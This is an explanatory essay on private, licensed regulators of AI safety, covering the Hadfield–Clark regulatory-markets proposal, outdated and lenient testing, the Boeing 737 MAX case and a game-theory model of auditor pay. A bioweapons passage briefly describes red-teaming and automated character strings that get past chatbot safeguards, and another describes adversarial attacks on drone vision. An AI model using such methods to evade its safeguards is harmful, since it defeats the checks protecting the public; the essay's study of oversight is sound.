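# Private regulators of AI safety and whether their goals and tests keep up with the technology

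## What private regulators do and how their rules can go out of date

A private regulator is a non-government organisation that companies pay, under contract, to set requirements for them and check whether they comply. Several proposals and laws would give such organisations part of the work of overseeing artificial intelligence (AI). US bills usually call them independent verification organisations. The main argument for them is that AI changes quickly while government rulemaking is slow, and a private firm with good engineers might close some of the gap. But a private firm's rules and tests can also go out of date, and a firm that depends on its clients' fees has a reason to be lenient with them.

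*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes a system of competing private regulators licensed by the government. The government decides what result it wants and can suspend or revoke a regulator's licence. The private regulator works out how to reach that result and imposes requirements on its clients. The regulated company, called the target, must hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one and can switch.

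Under direct regulation, a government agency writes the requirements and its own inspectors enforce them, with no private party in between. Under self-regulation, a company writes its own rules and judges its own compliance. An ordinary auditor is independent of the company, at least on paper, but only checks the company's conduct against a standard somebody else wrote and reports the result. A private regulator, unlike an auditor, can impose new requirements on the company and, in Hadfield and Clark's version, collect fines, because its contract and the government's authorisation give it those powers.

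Real arrangements can mix these roles. In *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, Pierce and Snyder counted 27 US states that outsource vehicle inspection to multiple licensed private firms and 11 that use state-run facilities. The private firms have a licence and paying customers, as a private regulator would, but the state writes the emissions limits, so the firms are closer to auditors.

Governments can also write their requirements in different ways. Performance-based regulation sets a result and lets the firm choose the method. The law professor Cary Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), gives the example of a limit on a firm's emissions. Management-based regulation, as Coglianese and Lazer define it in *Management-Based Regulation*, requires the firm to carry out a planning process aimed at a public goal, with some freedom over how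 it reaches that goal.

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) prefer the duty to plan as a way to regulate AI. They argue that fixed rules and uniform tests depend on products being fairly stable and having well-understood faults, whereas general-purpose AI models have too many uses and their developers keep changing them. They make an exception for narrow jobs, such as AI-assisted braking, where the system can take the same test as any other brakes. A company can revise its own risk plan as its products change, and outside auditors can check that it does.

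Hadfield and Clark are unconvinced. They say most Western AI rules already take this form and leave each company to decide what counts as a harm and how much of it is acceptable. In their alternative, the government sets an outcome goal, such as a maximum accident rate, and the private regulator picks the method for meeting it.

### Testing before release and measuring afterwards

Someone has to check whether companies meet an outcome goal. Ex ante testing is done before a product is released, to predict whether it will meet the goal, as when a laboratory rams a barrier into the side of a new car and reads the instruments on the dummies. Ex post measurement is done after release to find out whether the product met the goal, as when a researcher counts how many drivers of that model die in side crashes.

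The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body funded by the insurance industry (Consumer Reports), does both. It has run a side crash test since 2003. IIHS (2019) cites a study of ten years of crash data in which drivers of cars rated good were 70 percent less likely to die in a left-side crash than drivers of cars rated poor. Its researchers then compared ten measurements from the test with driver deaths and found that all ten were correlated with the risk of dying. For instance, each extra centimetre that the pillar between the doors moved inward was associated with a 3 percent rise in that risk.

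Measuring outcomes after a product is in use can show whether an earlier test predicted them, but it is slow. The comparison with driver deaths drew on cars from model years 1999 to 2016, because researchers had to wait for enough crashes to happen. If a product changes every few months, the results may describe a version that nobody uses any more.

### Four layers that age at different speeds

Technology changes faster than law, which Hadfield and Clark call the "pacing" problem, citing the legal scholar Gary Marchant. In his chapter *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant writes that some problems then fall under increasingly obsolete frameworks, and others get no meaningful oversight. For example, the European Union's AI Act was proposed in 2021, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and became law in 2024.

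The word "law" is too broad for a system with private regulators, because four parts of the system can go out of date: the outcome goal, the criteria for licensing regulators, the rules regulators set for companies, and the tests and measurements.

A legislature, or an agency acting under a statute, sets the outcome goal, and changing it usually takes years. The nearest figures come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit office, which has measured how long federal agencies take to write rules. The sixteen rules it used as case studies took about four years on average, with a range from about one year to nearly fourteen. Workplace safety standards took longer. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* puts their average for 1981 to 2010 at more than seven years, and the slowest took nineteen. Experts and officials blamed procedural requirements, shifting priorities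 and strict review by the courts.

Some of this delay is a choice. The Clean Air Act requires the US environmental agency to review certain pollution standards regularly, and officials there told GAO that this duty had helped. The workplace safety agency has no such duty. A goal can also stay current if it isn't tied to a particular technology. For example, a maximum death rate per mile driven doesn't have to be rewritten when cars get heavier, but it can miss a kind of harm that nobody had in mind when it was set.

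The licensing agency controls the criteria that a private regulator must meet. Setting up a licensing system from scratch takes "months, if not years", according to Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), which discusses licences for AI developers, not for their regulators. One reason is that there is no technical consensus on what the standards should be, as Guha, Lawrence and colleagues point out in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024). Later revisions could go faster if the criteria are loose. Hadfield and Clark would have an expert group judge applicants against the current state of the art and revisit its judgement often, so the standard could change without new written criteria, but applicants would know less about what standard they had to meet.

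The private regulator writes the rules for its clients and, where its contracts allow, can change them without going through a legislature or an agency's rulemaking procedure. A private system ought to be quickest at this step, perhaps taking weeks or months, but this is only a forecast. Rules written by private bodies can still take years. The EU left much of the technical detail of the AI Act to private standards bodies, and the work began in May 2023 and was projected to finish in 2026.

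Government rules of this kind can stay in force for a long time. In January 2026 the US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked the public which of its vehicle standards no longer serve a meaningful safety purpose. The request was part of a wider deregulation drive, so the answers may not all be reliable. Still, Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that the nearly forty comments identified many provisions that are arguably outdated.

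Whoever runs the tests and measurements controls them. This may be the private regulator, a government agency or an outside evaluator (an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour). Car testing suggests that tests can be slow to change, though one might expect them to change faster than other layers of regulation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) announced in November 2019 that it was preparing a harder side crash test and introduced it in October 2021. The new test replaced the old one in the criteria for the institute's two safety awards in 2023. According to IIHS, the lower award required only an acceptable rating until 2024, when it too began to require a good one.

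The government's five-star car ratings have changed more slowly. By 2019 they had gone nearly ten years without an update, according to FairWarning's *Star safety ratings, long helpful to car buyers, now languish* (2019). A 2021 law ordered improvements, which were to take effect for model year 2026, according to Consumer Reports. Claims Journal (2025) reported a delay to model year 2027, after a group representing nearly all the major carmakers complained that NHTSA hadn't published its procedures for pedestrian crash tests. The private tester was faster, though its update still took over four years from announcement to full effect. The two updates differ in scope, so the comparison is imperfect.

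### Out of date or lenient

A check can fail because it is out of date or because it is lenient, and the remedies are different. An out-of-date check no longer measures what matters, even if the assessor applies it honestly. A check is lenient when the assessor skews the result to please whoever is paying, which can happen even with the right test.

The old side crash test had gone out of date. Only about one vehicle in five earned a good rating at first, but by 2019, 99 percent did. The test was saturated, meaning that scores were too high to distinguish one car from another. Its barrier weighed 3,300 pounds, close to the weight of many SUVs in 2003, while the average SUV of model year 2019 weighed nearly 4,200. Side impacts still accounted for 23 percent of occupant deaths in passenger vehicles in 2018. IIHS engineers made the barrier heavier and raised its speed from 31 to 37 miles an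 hour, so the crash involved 82 percent more energy. IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* (2021) reports that one of twenty small SUVs earned a good rating in the new test. All twenty had a good rating in the original test, according to IIHS's *Most midsize SUVs perform well in new side test*.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct*, a study of 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities, found that garages with more competitors were more lenient. They passed cars at higher rates, and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. The legal limit was the same for all garages, but drivers could more easily go elsewhere when there were more garages nearby.

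Both failures lead to a high pass rate, which could also mean that the products are safe. Telling the two failures apart takes a further comparison. IIHS ran the same cars through a harder test, and the emissions researchers compared garages under more and less competitive pressure.

The two failures can make each other worse when an update would lose the regulator money or clients. Suppose carmakers had paid for the side crash test and could have taken their business to a rival laboratory. The new test would have required years of research and then taken a good rating away from nineteen clients out of twenty, while the rival kept using the old barrier. The laboratory would have had a strong reason to find the old test adequate for another year. IIHS could make the change partly because insurers fund it.

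Leniency can also keep an updated rule from having much effect. Pierce and Snyder found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately after the change. They also found a sharp break in the distribution of results right at the legal limit, as one would expect if inspectors were helping borderline cars pass. An inspector can retest such a car until it passes, or test a cleaner car in its place. On this evidence, the stricter limit probably improved recorded test results more than it improved air quality.

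A test can go out of date even when the companies being tested don't pay the tester. Carmakers don't hire NHTSA, yet in 2019 its programme gave four or five stars to 98 percent of the vehicles it tested. Government agencies can also come under pressure from industry. Hadfield and Clark list lobbying, shared professional networks and reliance on companies' own information as ways a regulator can be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the companies it oversees instead of the public.

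The same questions are useful for assessing both private and public regulators. Who sets the goal? Who measures whether companies meet it? Who pays the people doing the measuring? Who can update the goal, the licensing criteria, the rules and the tests, and do they lose anything by doing so?

Coglianese gives three examples of what can happen when the measurement is wrong. Volkswagen evaded a US limit on nitrogen oxides for seven years. US regulators set a standard for child-resistant medicine containers without checking whether adults could open them. Many adults couldn't easily do so and left the bottles open, which raised the risk of poisoning that the standard was meant to reduce. The first performance test for air bags used dummies the size of an average man. The government wrote a better test only after it became apparent that air bags which met the standard put children and smaller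 adults at additional risk.

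## The Clark–Hadfield proposal for a market of licensed regulators

The proposal dates from December 2019, a few months after OpenAI released its language model GPT-2. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, one of the developers that such a market would regulate. Gillian Hadfield, then at the University of Toronto, had introduced the general idea in a 2017 book on law in a global economy. In the preprint *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), they argued mainly that AI was moving faster than governments could write rules, and that private companies were spending far more on building AI than anyone was spending on ways to regulate it.

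Hadfield and Clark's 2026 version, published in the law journal Jurimetrics, keeps the mechanism almost unchanged but adds an objection about democracy. By then governments had begun leaving the details of AI rules to private standards bodies, whose committees consist mostly of engineers employed by industry. Hadfield and Clark accept this for screw threads and steam boilers, where everyone agrees on the goal, but not for questions such as what counts as discrimination, where people disagree and a government has to answer to voters. Legislators have since taken up parts of the idea in measures including a 2026 pilot in Connecticut and a federal bill, according to LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

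### How the market would work

The government first sets outcome goals, which can be numbers or principles, such as keeping the public confident in road safety. Some of these choices are political even when they look technical. For example, statisticians have several measures of bias in a hiring tool, and no tool can satisfy all of them at once. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, suggests that the government could pick one measure and set the level that bias must stay below.

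The government then licenses several private regulators, which may be businesses or non-profits. Each has to show that its methods can achieve the outcomes, but the methods can differ. In an example about facial recognition, Hadfield and Clark imagine seven regulators. Three audit the data that developers use to train a system, three run statistical tests on the system in operation, and one convenes jury-like panels to judge test cases. One country licenses all seven. Another distrusts the panels and licenses the other six, while a third doubts that good training data is enough and licenses only the four that look at how the system behaves. A developer chooses its regulator partly based on which countries it wants to sell in.

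Every company in the market must then hire one of the licensed regulators, and its contract may require it to hand over data. Hadfield writes that a company in good standing with its regulator is in good standing with the government, and a company that fails to hire a regulator faces penalties.

The government then audits the results. It might compare accident rates among the carmakers that each regulator oversees, check a random sample of transactions from a regulator's banks for money laundering, or try to hack drones that a regulator has approved. A regulator that fails these checks risks losing its licence.

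Having several regulators is supposed to make that threat believable. If there were only one, revoking its licence would leave every company without a regulator, so the government would be unlikely to do it, and both sides would know that. With several, its clients could move to a rival. Clark and Hadfield had seen this problem with credit rating agencies. So many financial rules relied on their ratings that the government couldn't credibly threaten to withdraw the agencies' approved status.

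The US already has a private regulator of this general type in finance. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a membership body that writes rules for securities brokers and can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, has to approve its rules. FINRA differs from the proposed regulators in that it has no competitors and, as Hadfield notes, the Commission doesn't judge it by outcomes.

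### Competing on cost but not on safety

Companies would choose among licensed regulators by cost and efficiency. According to Clark and Hadfield, the regulators would not compete on how well they achieve public goals, because each must show it achieves them to get and keep a licence. Suppose one regulator can keep accident rates under the ceiling with a month of road tests, and another can do it by analysing data the cars already collect. The second is cheaper to work with and wins clients, and the roads are as safe as before.

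This is true only to the extent that the government can measure the outcome. If it measures loosely, a regulator can save its clients money by checking less and still appear to meet the goal. The emissions garages in the previous section all had the same legal limit to enforce, and they still competed on leniency.

Competing on cost alone also does little to keep the goal up to date. A regulator has no reason to do better than the goal requires, so if the goal falls behind, raising it would only add to the regulator's costs. Clark and Hadfield suggest two partial answers. The agency could publish its findings, so that a regulator that raised standards would gain a reputation for it, or it could give that regulator exclusive access to a share of the market for a time. Either way, regulators would also be competing on safety, and exclusive access would suspend competition for the clients involved.

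Hadfield and Clark also expect entrepreneurs to notice problems that companies and officials would rather ignore, because solving them would be profitable. That seems right for problems that an existing goal covers. But an entrepreneur who notices a new kind of harm has no guaranteed customers until a government requires companies to buy the service.

### Attacks on commercial drones

The preprint's worked example concerns adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to fool a machine-learning model. In a well-known demonstration, researchers added a faint pattern to a picture of a panda, and a model that had recognised the panda then classified it as a gibbon with near certainty. Attackers can sometimes fool a model without having access to it by changing physical objects that its camera will see, which is a worry for a drone that navigates by camera.

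In Clark and Hadfield's example, a national aviation agency or even a city sets the goal, which could include a maximum rate of successful attacks on drones in use. Drone makers, delivery firms and software suppliers then have to use a licensed regulator. The regulator tests a client's model before deployment and keeps some attack types secret, so clients can't just train their models to pass. It might also help clients with adversarial training, which means training a model on altered inputs until it learns to resist them.

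Adversarial training takes a lot of computing and can make drones worse at their jobs. Regulators can therefore compete for clients by achieving the required resistance with less computing and less loss of performance. But a regulator that helps with the training and then runs the test is partly assessing its own work.

The tests in this example should stay current, because researchers keep breaking published defences and a regulator could add new attacks to its hidden set without asking permission. The scope of regulation could also grow. A first licence might cover one class of model in one kind of drone, and a regulator that wanted more business would develop new techniques and ask the agency to extend the licence. The goal is harder to rely on, because an agency can count only the attacks that somebody notices, and a crash caused by an attack may look like any other crash.

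### Bioweapons and "high confidence"

By 2026 the authors had turned to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, and to the risk that someone would use one to make a biological weapon. Testers check for this risk by red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find out whether they can make it do something harmful. Developers were already paying outsiders to do this. Anthropic, for instance, hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific in 2023 to examine whether its systems could speed up work on biological weapons.

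In Hadfield and Clark's version, the government first announces when it expects to license red-teaming companies and the date by which every frontier model developer must have a contract with one. It then appoints an expert group to judge applicants against a general principle. A company's testing must warrant "high confidence" that a model can resist "state-of-the-art" attempts to use it to make non-state actors better at producing certain toxins. The group decides what those phrases mean. It gives early guidance, rules on the first applicants, and re-examines the licensees' methods, perhaps quite often at first. Over time it may add more specific requirements or numerical measures.

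Suppose that in the first year the best-known way around a model's safeguards is for skilled people to write clever requests. A licensee that employs a good team of them might satisfy the group. Researchers then publish a program that finds strings of seemingly meaningless characters that get past the safeguards when added to a request, as happened with ChatGPT and other chatbots in 2023. "State-of-the-art" now includes the program, and the group can suspend a licensee that still relies only on people to write the requests. The amount of testing needed for "high confidence" can also change. A week might be enough for a model with little ability in biology but far too short for a more capable successor.

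Whether a model passes depends on what the experts compare it with. Hadfield describes the goal as no increase in risk over existing methods and tools that don't involve AI. If the comparison included AI models already on sale, each release would raise the baseline risk, and a developer could pass with a model only slightly more dangerous than the last one.

This arrangement could keep three of the four layers fairly current. The expert group updates the licensing criteria by reinterpreting them, and its repeated reviews give the private regulators a reason to update their rules and tests. The government still sets the fourth layer, the outcome goal. Its principle covers three categories of toxin classified by the US Centers for Disease Control, so a model that helped with a weapon outside those categories, or with a cyberattack, could still pass. The government would also have to find and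 pay the experts, and replace them when their knowledge became outdated.

Hadfield and Clark describe the group as focusing on outcome measures, but this overstates the role of outcomes. The experts' confidence that nobody will misuse a model is a prediction, based on their judgment of the quality of tests done in advance. Bioweapon attacks are too rare to count as a way of comparing regulators, so the example has no real equivalent of the accident rate, which would reveal a lenient or mistaken regulator of driverless cars.

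Finding independent experts could be difficult too. Beth Barnes, who founded the model evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, whom the US government appointed to lead safety work at its AI Safety Institute in 2024, had both worked at OpenAI. That doesn't make either of them biased, but Clark and Hadfield list overlapping professional networks as one of the routes to capture.

### Whether investment would keep up

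In both versions, the main reason for having a market is that profit would draw money and engineers into regulatory technology, new tools for testing, monitoring and controlling AI. Clark and Hadfield contrast Alphabet's 2017 research budget of $16.5 billion with about $6 billion for the whole US National Science Foundation. The 2026 article cites a Georgetown University estimate that only 2 percent of AI research concerned safety. The authors hope that a safety team at a developer such as OpenAI would leave to start a company, turn its research into tests, and sell them to the rest of the industry.

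Banking offers some evidence that a legal duty can create a market for compliance technology. After the 2008 crisis, governments required far more reporting and stress testing from banks, and private vendors met most of the demand for software to do it. But as Hadfield and Clark acknowledge, those vendors mostly automated requirements that governments had already written. A regulator of AI would have to work out what to require, using methods that largely don't exist yet.

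The legal profession in England and Wales provides a closer test. A 2007 law set up a board that approves and oversees the bodies that regulate lawyers, and Clark and Hadfield say the scheme has all the features of their proposal. By the time of the preprint, there were nine approved regulators. New kinds of law firm took about a third of the market within three to six years, but the regulators went on working much as they had before.

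Clark and Hadfield blame the difficulty of switching regulators. Each regulator oversaw a particular profession, such as solicitors or barristers, so a lawyer who wanted a different regulator would have had to qualify again. This explanation is plausible, but the case still gives no example of competition producing better regulation. An AI developer would also find it hard to switch, since a new regulator would need secure access to its models and time to learn its systems. The preprint suggests making the old regulator pass on its test sets and results for that client. This would make switching easier, but regulators would have less reason to invest if a rival could receive some of the work they had paid for.

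The preprint's most encouraging case is medical devices. Since 2017, a single audit by an approved private organisation has satisfied regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the US. The number of manufacturers taking part rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, with 14 audit organisations competing for their business. A market for private audits can evidently grow quickly when governments accept the results. But these auditors apply standards that governments have chosen, and Clark and Hadfield thought it too early to judge how well the programme worked.

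Frontier AI may be a small market for private regulators. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a blog post on what safety rules cost, cites around $25 million for testing and $25 billion for training runs. If five developers each paid a private regulator $25 million a year, and four regulators split the work evenly, each would take in about $31 million. That might be enough to do the testing, which can cost much less than building a model, but it may not be enough to attract venture capital and hire engineers away from the developers.

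The same post argues that fees are the wrong measure of the burden outside evaluators place on a developer, because evaluators also cause delays, and speed matters a great deal to developers. If so, regulators would compete largely by causing less delay. They would do this partly with better tools and partly by asking fewer questions, and their clients would have little reason to care which.

Demand also depends on the law. The forum post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* objects that a worrying test result achieves nothing unless regulation requires action on it. A regulatory market would meet this objection, because regulators could impose requirements and companies would face penalties for leaving the market. The post also complains that evaluators sometimes have reasons to side with AI companies against regulation. A regulatory market would not help with this, because AI companies would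 be paying their regulators.

The proposal also assumes that governments can judge results without knowing how to produce them. Hadfield accepts that they would need technical staff, though perhaps fewer or of a different kind. The assumption is convincing for road accidents, where an official can read the figures without understanding the software. It is much less convincing for bioweapons, where the government's experts must know the latest attacks about as well as the licensed regulators do.

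Clark and Hadfield add that a government might oversee five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. That would considerably reduce its workload in banking or hiring, but would make almost no difference for frontier models, which only a handful of companies train. Others who have studied the practicalities also find government the weak point. Stanford HAI warns that licensing AI developers would need a dedicated agency, and the same would probably be true of licensing their regulators. In April 2024, 33 experts met in Toronto to work out how to put the proposal into practice. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?*, they concluded that governments still needed clearer goals, more technical expertise and more responsive procedures, and they also wanted pilot projects.

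A legal requirement to hire private regulators would probably increase investment in testing. But there is no evidence yet that this investment would keep pace with AI, and the English legal case suggests that a badly designed market might produce very little of it.

### The authors' warnings and the Boeing 737 MAX

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition between regulators could fail. It is hard to sustain if only two or three companies develop a type of AI, because it requires each regulator to have several clients and a real risk of losing them. Even in a larger market, one regulator might dominate, or the regulators might collude. Hadfield and Clark suggest competition law, caps on market share and rules that make switching easier. They also hope that regulators would find enough clients by working in many countries.

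The more serious risk is capture, in which a private regulator helps its clients cheat on the government's goals. Hadfield replies that capture is probably no more likely than with a public agency and may be less likely. If the government catches a private regulator helping clients cheat, the regulator loses all its business, and its competitors have a reason to expose it. Fees and investment can also pay for expertise that a public agency couldn't afford.

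These are fair points, but they depend on somebody noticing the leniency. A client threatening to leave is a more immediate problem for a regulator than the loss of its licence. In a market with five clients, losing one could cost a regulator a large part of its income. Competitors might also keep quiet about leniency if they wanted the same clients next year.

Clark and Hadfield also worry that legislators might start dictating technical details after a bad accident, and that companies expecting this would take their private regulators less seriously. In the preprint, they add that poorer countries could rely on richer ones to oversee the regulators. This would save the poorer countries money, but if too many governments did it, the regulators would get too little oversight.

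Clark and Hadfield use Boeing as their main warning about oversight. Two 737 MAX airliners crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after flight software behaved in ways that Boeing had documented poorly and pilots hadn't trained for. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the checking of Boeing's aircraft to Boeing. Originally, the FAA appointed individual engineers inside the company, whom the company paid but who reported directly to the agency. Later, it instead approved a unit within the company, which chose its own staff, and the company managed them. Clark and Hadfield attribute the change to the pacing problem, since aviation was growing faster than the FAA's ability to oversee it.

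Government inspectors had reported the weaknesses years before the crashes. In 2012 they found that FAA managers had overturned a staff recommendation to remove a Boeing administrator from the scheme. In 2015 they reported that one FAA inspector, responsible for nearly 400 people working on the agency's behalf, had reviewed the work of nine of them in a year. The office overseeing Boeing wasn't in the FAA's staffing model, so the agency couldn't tell whether it had enough inspectors there.

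People still cite the oversight of Boeing as a model for AI. A commentary in Fortune (2026) points out that Boeing wouldn't decide alone whether a plane with a structural problem was ready to fly, whereas AI developers decide for themselves what counts as passing a test. Boeing does formally need outside approval, but its own employees did most of the review behind that approval for the 737 MAX.

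Clark and Hadfield think an independent regulator would have done better. They imagine a safety company, spun out of a manufacturer, whose goal is to guarantee that new aircraft are safe and that typical pilots can learn to fly them within a day. It would have had to test the software with real pilots, and its staff wouldn't have taken orders from Boeing managers. But Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large airliners, so the company would have depended on one or two customers. It would also have answered to the FAA, whose managers were overruling their own inspectors.

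Boeing was checking itself, so the case is weak evidence of how independent private regulators would behave. It is better evidence of how the government would perform its role. The FAA had the legal power to supervise Boeing's unit and had received written warnings for years, but it still didn't provide the staff to do it. Fees from companies could pay for the private regulators, but as the 2026 article concedes, a legislature would still have to fund the agency that oversees them.

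### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, discussed the proposal in issue 55 of his Alignment Newsletter. He seems to have read an early draft, since the same issue covers the collapse of Google's AI ethics board in April 2019. Shah liked the division of labour between government and private regulators. He especially liked the idea of researchers founding regulators themselves, though he wasn't sure how likely that was. He thought the model could work for driverless cars and adversarial attacks.

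Shah found the proposal harder to apply to alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. If alignment is very difficult and people get only one attempt at it, a regulator would need clear rules that guarantee, without any testing, that a superintelligent system isn't misaligned. Shah didn't see how anyone could write such rules. If people instead get plenty of experience with systems whose failures aren't catastrophic, they could improve their methods and eventually turn them into useful rules. Shah thought the second case more likely, but he still didn't know what rules he would choose.

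A commenter, apc, asked whether ordinary government regulation would do any better, or whether Shah thought no regulation could help. The commenter argued that regulation might stop companies from cutting corners to beat each other, even if alignment is very hard. The commenter would also rather have an informed group in charge, such as the policy and safety staff of a leading lab, than a less informed agency.

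Shah agreed that regulation could help with races between companies. As best he remembered some months later, he was doubtful about rules that attack the technical problem directly. In his example of car safety, a government can demand direct evidence, such as a test that crashes every design into a wall to check that the airbags deploy, or it can demand evidence of thinking about safety, such as five person-years of analysis by people with a degree in automotive safety. He read the proposal as relying mostly on direct evidence, which is very hard to get when there is only one attempt. Evidence of thinking can be produced in any scenario.

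Neither of them claimed that a government agency would do better, and it's hard to see why it would, since an agency can't run a test that nobody knows how to design. Still, the objection is a bigger problem for a regulatory market than for some other systems, because the government finds bad regulators by auditing results and removing those whose clients do badly. That is no use if the first bad result is a catastrophe. The preference for people from a leading lab also has a drawback, because the people who know the most about the technology are the least independent of the companies that build it.

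If a company can offer only evidence of its thinking, the private regulator ends up checking that the company has analysed its own risks. This is close to the duty to plan that Coglianese and Crum favour and that Hadfield and Clark wanted to improve on. A rule requiring five person-years of analysis would rarely need updating and could apply to a system that nobody can safely test. But it measures effort, so a company could comply by spending all five person-years on the wrong risks.

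## A game-theory model of how to pay private regulators

Clark and Hadfield expect competition to push private regulators to invest in better tests, but that depends on what regulators earn money for. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to compare two ways for a government to top up a regulator's income. A bounty incentive pays the regulator for each unsafe company it catches. A vigilant incentive pays by default, and the government takes the money back if the regulator misses unsafe behaviour it should have caught. In the model, the bounty achieves almost nothing. Vigilant pay works under some conditions, but it relies on the government to discover what the regulator missed.

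The work came out as a preprint in March 2023 and in July 2023 as a short conference abstract, *A tale of two regulatory markets*. The journal version, Bova et al. (2024), calls the regulators "auditors" and the bounties "adversarial incentives", and tests how much the results depend on the assumptions.

### The race and the regulators

The model has 50 AI companies and 50 private regulators. The government sets the pay scheme and requires every company to use a regulator, but it isn't a player.

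In the model, companies race in pairs to bring out a new AI capability, and the winner gets a large prize. Developing safely has a small cost. Skipping safety makes a company faster but risks a disaster that would wipe out its winnings.

In one of the paper's main settings, an unsafe company is 1.5 times as fast as a safe one and has a 60 percent risk of disaster. Each company can expect a payoff of 49 if both are safe and 30 if both are unsafe, in arbitrary units averaged over the length of the race. But a safe company that races an unsafe one loses the prize and gets −1, the cost of its precautions. Both companies would be better off if both were safe, but being the only safe one is the worst position, so companies move towards taking risks. Bova and colleagues call the conditions in which this happens the "dilemma zone".

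Regulators can be high-quality or low-quality. A high-quality regulator has paid for the staff and tools to evaluate the newest systems. It catches an unsafe company 60 percent of the time and then slows that company to half the speed of a safe one. This raises a safe company's expected payoff against an unsafe rival from −1 to 39, which makes choosing safety much less risky. A low-quality regulator has in effect let its tests go out of date to save money, and it catches no unsafe companies.

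Companies see which kind of regulator they have before they decide how to behave. They have three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or safe only under a high-quality regulator.

Without government money, a high-quality regulator earns one unit less than a low-quality one. This is partly because of the cost of talent and equipment, and partly because Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more to regulators who seem likely to judge them favourably. Leniency enters the model only through these higher payments, because regulators never hide what they find or take side payments.

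### How strategies spread

Classical game theory usually works out what fully rational players would do. Evolutionary game theory, which began in biology, works out which strategies spread when players copy others who are doing well. Here, a company picked at random looks at another company and may copy its strategy, and regulators do the same with other regulators. The probability of copying is

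1 / (1 + e^(−β × (the other's payoff − one's own payoff)))

where β is how strongly players respond to success. If β is zero, copying is a coin toss. Bova and colleagues choose values that make a player at least 90 percent likely to copy a strategy that earns one standard deviation more than its own.

In the model, players occasionally try a different strategy at random, but so rarely that each new strategy either dies out or takes over before the next one appears. So nearly all the time, all the companies use one strategy and all the regulators use one of their own, which leaves six possible combinations. The results are the share of time the system spends in each combination.

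Copying seems a reasonable assumption for a young industry where nobody knows what good testing costs. The assumption is less convincing for a few very large companies that plan years ahead, as the preprint acknowledges.

### An illustration with invented sums

Suppose keeping tests up to date costs a regulator $1 million, and the government offers $2 million, either as a bounty or as vigilant pay. The dollar amounts are made up, but the formulas and the 60 percent detection rate come from the model. The table gives the regulator's profit in millions of dollars.

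| How companies behave | Bounty: high-quality | Bounty: low-quality | Vigilant: high-quality | Vigilant: low-quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe | 0.2 | 0 | −0.28 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality regulator | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

While companies are unsafe, a high-quality regulator has a 60 percent chance of earning a $2 million bounty. That is worth $1.2 million on average, more than the $1 million its tests cost. Once companies see that the tests work, they start behaving safely. The regulator then has nobody to catch and no bounties to earn, so it stops paying for the tests, and companies go back to taking risks.

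Under vigilant pay, the regulator with good tests catches nobody because the tests deter its clients from being unsafe. It still keeps the $2 million and makes a profit of $1 million. If it drops the tests, its clients become unsafe, it misses them, and the government takes the money back.

Vigilant pay works less well in the other two rows. If companies are unsafe whatever the regulator does, good testing loses money, because the regulator must catch both racing companies to keep its pay and has a 36 percent chance of doing so. If companies are safe whatever the regulator does, a low-quality regulator makes more, because there are no unsafe companies for it to miss. Regulators can therefore become complacent under vigilant pay too, and some do in the simulations.

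The problem with bounties resembles an older result about inspectors. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) explains that in a standard inspection game, a larger penalty for wrongdoing makes the inspector check less often, while compliance depends only on the inspector's own payoffs. Heavier fines on AI companies therefore wouldn't necessarily make up for paying a regulator badly.

### When each scheme reduces unsafe development

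In the paper's simulations of bounties, no regulator invests in good tests, and companies behave as if there were no regulators. But the simulations are a weak test of bounties in general, because they use a bounty of 1.2 units, which is worth only 0.72 on average to a regulator that has spent 1. That wouldn't cover the regulator's cost even if every company were unsafe.

According to the journal version, spending more on bounties wouldn't help. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by an overlapping group, points to a slightly better outcome. Its model adds a population of users and a reward for catching unsafe developers that more than covers the cost of enforcement. Some simulations settle into an endless cycle in which unsafe developers appear, regulators start enforcing, developers comply, enforcement stops paying, and unsafe developers return. That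 is better than no enforcement, but if the technology changes quickly, regulators would begin each round of enforcement with tests left over from the last one.

Bova et al. found that vigilant pay still worked when bounties made up 10 percent of the money, but not when they made up 20 percent. They also warn about hidden bounties, such as a ratings system that rates regulators as more trustworthy when they catch more companies. Regulators might then exaggerate what they find. Software companies' bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting security flaws, avoid this problem because the company offers the reward itself and generally isn't punished for the flaw.

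Vigilant pay has to be larger than the profit gap between the two kinds of regulator, which is one unit in the model. The minimum rises if low-quality regulators catch some unsafe companies. If they caught half, the formula gives a minimum of 1.33 units. If the profit gap disappears, good testing becomes the norm.

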